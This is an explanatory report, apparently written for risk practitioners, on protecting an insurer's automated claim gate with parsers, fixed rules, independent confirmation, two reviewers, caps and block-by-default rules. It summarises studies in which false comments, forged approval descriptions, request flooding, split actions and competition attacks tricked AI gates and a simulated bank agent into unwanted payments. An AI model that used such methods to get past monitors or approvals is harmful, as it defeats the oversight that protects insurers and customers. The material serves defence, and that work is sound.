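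A gate that sent the least confident 10% of normal cases to review only reduced the share of attacks that got through from 60% to 54%. When 46% of all cases went to review, 25% of attacks still got through. If reviewers had known which cases to pick, the same amount of work would have stopped every attack.

For these models, the insurer would need to choose cases for a second check another way, such as by amount or at random. Jev did better in Birur and colleagues' tests, where a gate caught most of the wrong answers. An insurer can find out which pattern its own model follows only by testing it on attacked claims.

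### Plain values and fixed rules

A check that works differently from a model can be immune to text that fools the model. For example, a parser is ordinary software that extracts a plain value, such as a number or a date, and discards everything else. If a garage writes a comment next to the total on its invoice, the parser keeps only the total, so the comment can't influence later steps.

In *One Word Opens the Gate*, parsing the fields cut the success rate of false comments from an average of 53% to zero on every model and policy. But forbidden values that resembled permitted ones still succeeded between 20% and 50% of the time.

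The researchers then replaced the model with a fixed rule applied to the parsed values. The rule decided every test case correctly under both attacks. If software can reduce a decision to a few plain values, the decision may not need a model.

However, the benchmark was bound to favour rules. The researchers generated each case from six known properties, such as where the agent was sending data and whether the user had approved, and stated them in the text. The policies were rules about those same properties, so a program that could read the properties had all the information it needed to apply them.

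The study also used three collections of real messages, where the task was to recognise toxic requests or attempts to manipulate an AI. Nobody could write such a rule for these messages, because no field in a message records whether it is toxic. One of the defences reduced the attack success rate from 63.2% to 3.5% on one collection, but still let through 68.0% and 84.6% of attacks on the other two.

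The insurer can use rules to check whether the policy was in force on the day of the accident, whether the claim is within its limit and whether the garage is on an approved list, but no rule can establish whether the claimant's story is believable. The insurer could therefore apply the rules first and use a model only to assess the story, with no way for the model to approve a claim that the rules have refused. Text that persuades the model would not affect the rules, so these two checks would be much closer to independent than two language models would be.

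The main drawback of rules and restricted inputs is that they reject unusual but legitimate cases. On one policy, showing the model only the relevant fields made it refuse 68.7% of permitted actions, up from about 26%. A rule also uses whatever value it receives, even a false one. For example, a parser will correctly read a total of 480 from an invoice that the claimant forged.

### Confirmation from an independent source

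To detect a forged invoice, the insurer needs information that the claimant didn't supply. It could phone the garage on a number from its own records, since the forger could answer a number printed on the invoice. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) recommends this kind of confirmation against fraud with AI-generated voices and messages, but doesn't measure how well it works. The calls take staff time, delay honest claims, and don't help if the garage is part of the fraud.

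AI agents that ask for approval before acting raise the same problem, because the agent often writes the description that the approver reads. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects an action only if someone who controls the agent cannot produce the approval, and if the approval covers exactly the action that follows. They compare this with European payment rules, under which a customer's approval code is valid only for the amount and recipient that the customer saw.

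The researchers built a system in which separate software, out of the agent's reach, writes the description from the action itself.

| Approver | Agent writes the description | Separate software writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated approver who compares the description with the task | 54% of forged descriptions succeed | 3% succeed |
| 15 language models as approvers | 30% of attacks caught | 98% caught |

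The approvers in the second row were the same models each time. They had failed mainly because they were reading the attacker's account of events. This suggests that an insurer should improve the information given to its second check before buying a better model.

With the trustworthy description, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test material, so the real rate may be lower. Asking for approval on a separate phone had no measurable benefit over a trustworthy display on the agent's own computer, although a phone would matter more if the attacker controlled that computer.

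An attacker who flooded the approver with repeated requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even with a limit on requests. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with a simulated person and had no data on real people, so these rates are only a rough guide to how staff would behave.

### Two people

A firm can also require two people to approve any payment above a set amount, each confirming the request separately. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* recommends this, arguing that deceiving two people at once takes much more work. It gives no measurements for this either, and the second approval adds less protection if whatever deceives one person is likely to deceive the other.

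Suppose each of the insurer's two reviewers misses one false claim in five. If they work independently, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of false claims get past both. If the second reviewer sees the first one's signature and misses 80% of what the first one missed, 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% get past both.

This difference determines when a second reviewer is worth paying for. Suppose a second review costs 5 and one claim in ten is false. An independent second reviewer catches an extra 16% of false claims, which is 1.6% of all claims, so the review pays for itself when the loss from a false claim exceeds about 313 (5 / 0.016). A reviewer who relies on the signature catches only an extra 0.4% of all claims, so the loss must exceed 1,250. Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second costs almost nothing and, in this example, means the second review catches four times as many additional false claims.

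### Caps and lists of recipients

A cap limits the damage when every other check fails. If the insurer pays automatically only up to 500, a fraudster who fools the software once gets at most 500. But splitting an action to stay below an approval limit is one of the twelve attacks that Kodathala and colleagues define. A fraudster can split a large claim into several small ones, so the insurer also needs a cap on the total for each claimant and each bank account.

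A person must review every claim above the cap. In the earlier example, the insurer's software settled 9,000 claims a day, and its reviewers had time for only 200 more. The cap would have to be high enough that no more than 200 of those 9,000 claims, or about 2%, exceeded it. If 200 did, the reviewers would have no time left to absorb a deliberate overload.

The best measurements concern AI agents that make payments. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, collected 4,371 attacks that people had written for a public competition to trick an agent at a simulated bank into sending money. The study replayed them against 14 models, with and without a fixed check outside the model. In three of the configurations, the check allowed only payments to listed recipients, up to a set amount.

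| | Model alone | Model with the fixed check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Transfers to recipients not on the list | 140 | 0 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |

The check refused only 187 of 25,640 payment requests, so its perfect record didn't come from blocking most payments. The models alone also did well, failing about 0.2% of the time, and two of 790 sessions produced half of those failures. Because attempts within a session resemble each other, Uchibeke counts by session and puts the highest plausible failure rate with the check at 0.38%.

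These results support lists of recipients more than caps, because the main measure was whether money went to someone who wasn't on the list. An attacker could still trigger a payment to a listed recipient, and the study didn't judge whether those payments were legitimate. Every message came from the competition, so the study couldn't show how often the list would stop an honest payment to a new recipient. Uchibeke works for APort, the company behind the check, but has released the data and the scoring code.

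### Blocking by default

A gate also needs a rule for when a check crashes, takes too long or disagrees with another check. One such rule is to block by default, which means refusing the action unless every check has approved it.

The strictest version gives the software no power to act. In another configuration of Uchibeke's test, the agent had no permission to make payments, but its instructions told it to try. Without the fixed check, 5,362 of 22,320 runs included a successful payment. With it, none of 20,109 runs did, and the check blocked all 9,385 requests. This is good evidence that the check worked when the model tried to pay, but it doesn't show how easily attackers can trick a model, because the instructions already told it to pay.

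When the check is only a model with a stricter threshold, it can refuse many permitted actions. For one policy, *One Word Opens the Gate* lowered the probability at which a model blocks an action from 0.50 to 0.40. Successful attacks fell from 68.7% to 10.0%, but the share of permitted actions that the model refused rose from 26.0% to 70.7%. At 0.30, the model blocked everything.

Paying by default might even look cheaper to the insurer. Suppose its fraud model fails for an hour, during which 400 claims arrive and 5% are false. Paying them all costs 20 × 90 = 1,800, while blocking them all costs 380 × 10 = 3,800. But paying by default gives fraudsters a reason to watch for failures or cause them, and they need to add only 23 false claims to make paying more expensive than blocking.

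Holding the claims until the model is working again would avoid both problems. Most customers can wait an hour for a claim, though a shop can't wait that long for a card payment. A saboteur could cause the failure just to delay honest customers, so the insurer needs to limit how long it holds a claim before a person takes over.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, is one permitted way to achieve this, but it is optional, and the article doesn't require the redundant parts to fail independently. A firm that adds a second, very similar model would have redundancy but might gain little protection.

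Article 15's requirements on attacks are firmer. High-risk systems must resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Systems that keep learning after release must also limit the risk that biased outputs affect their future inputs. A similar problem occurred when the bank in the earlier study trained its detector on frauds it had missed. The article requires providers to state their systems' accuracy but sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

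*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include judging people's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems connected with products that other EU safety laws cover. The first date would probably apply to the lender's model. The requirements may not cover the motor insurer's fraud gate, because the insurance uses in Annex III concern risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

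Systems already in use before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
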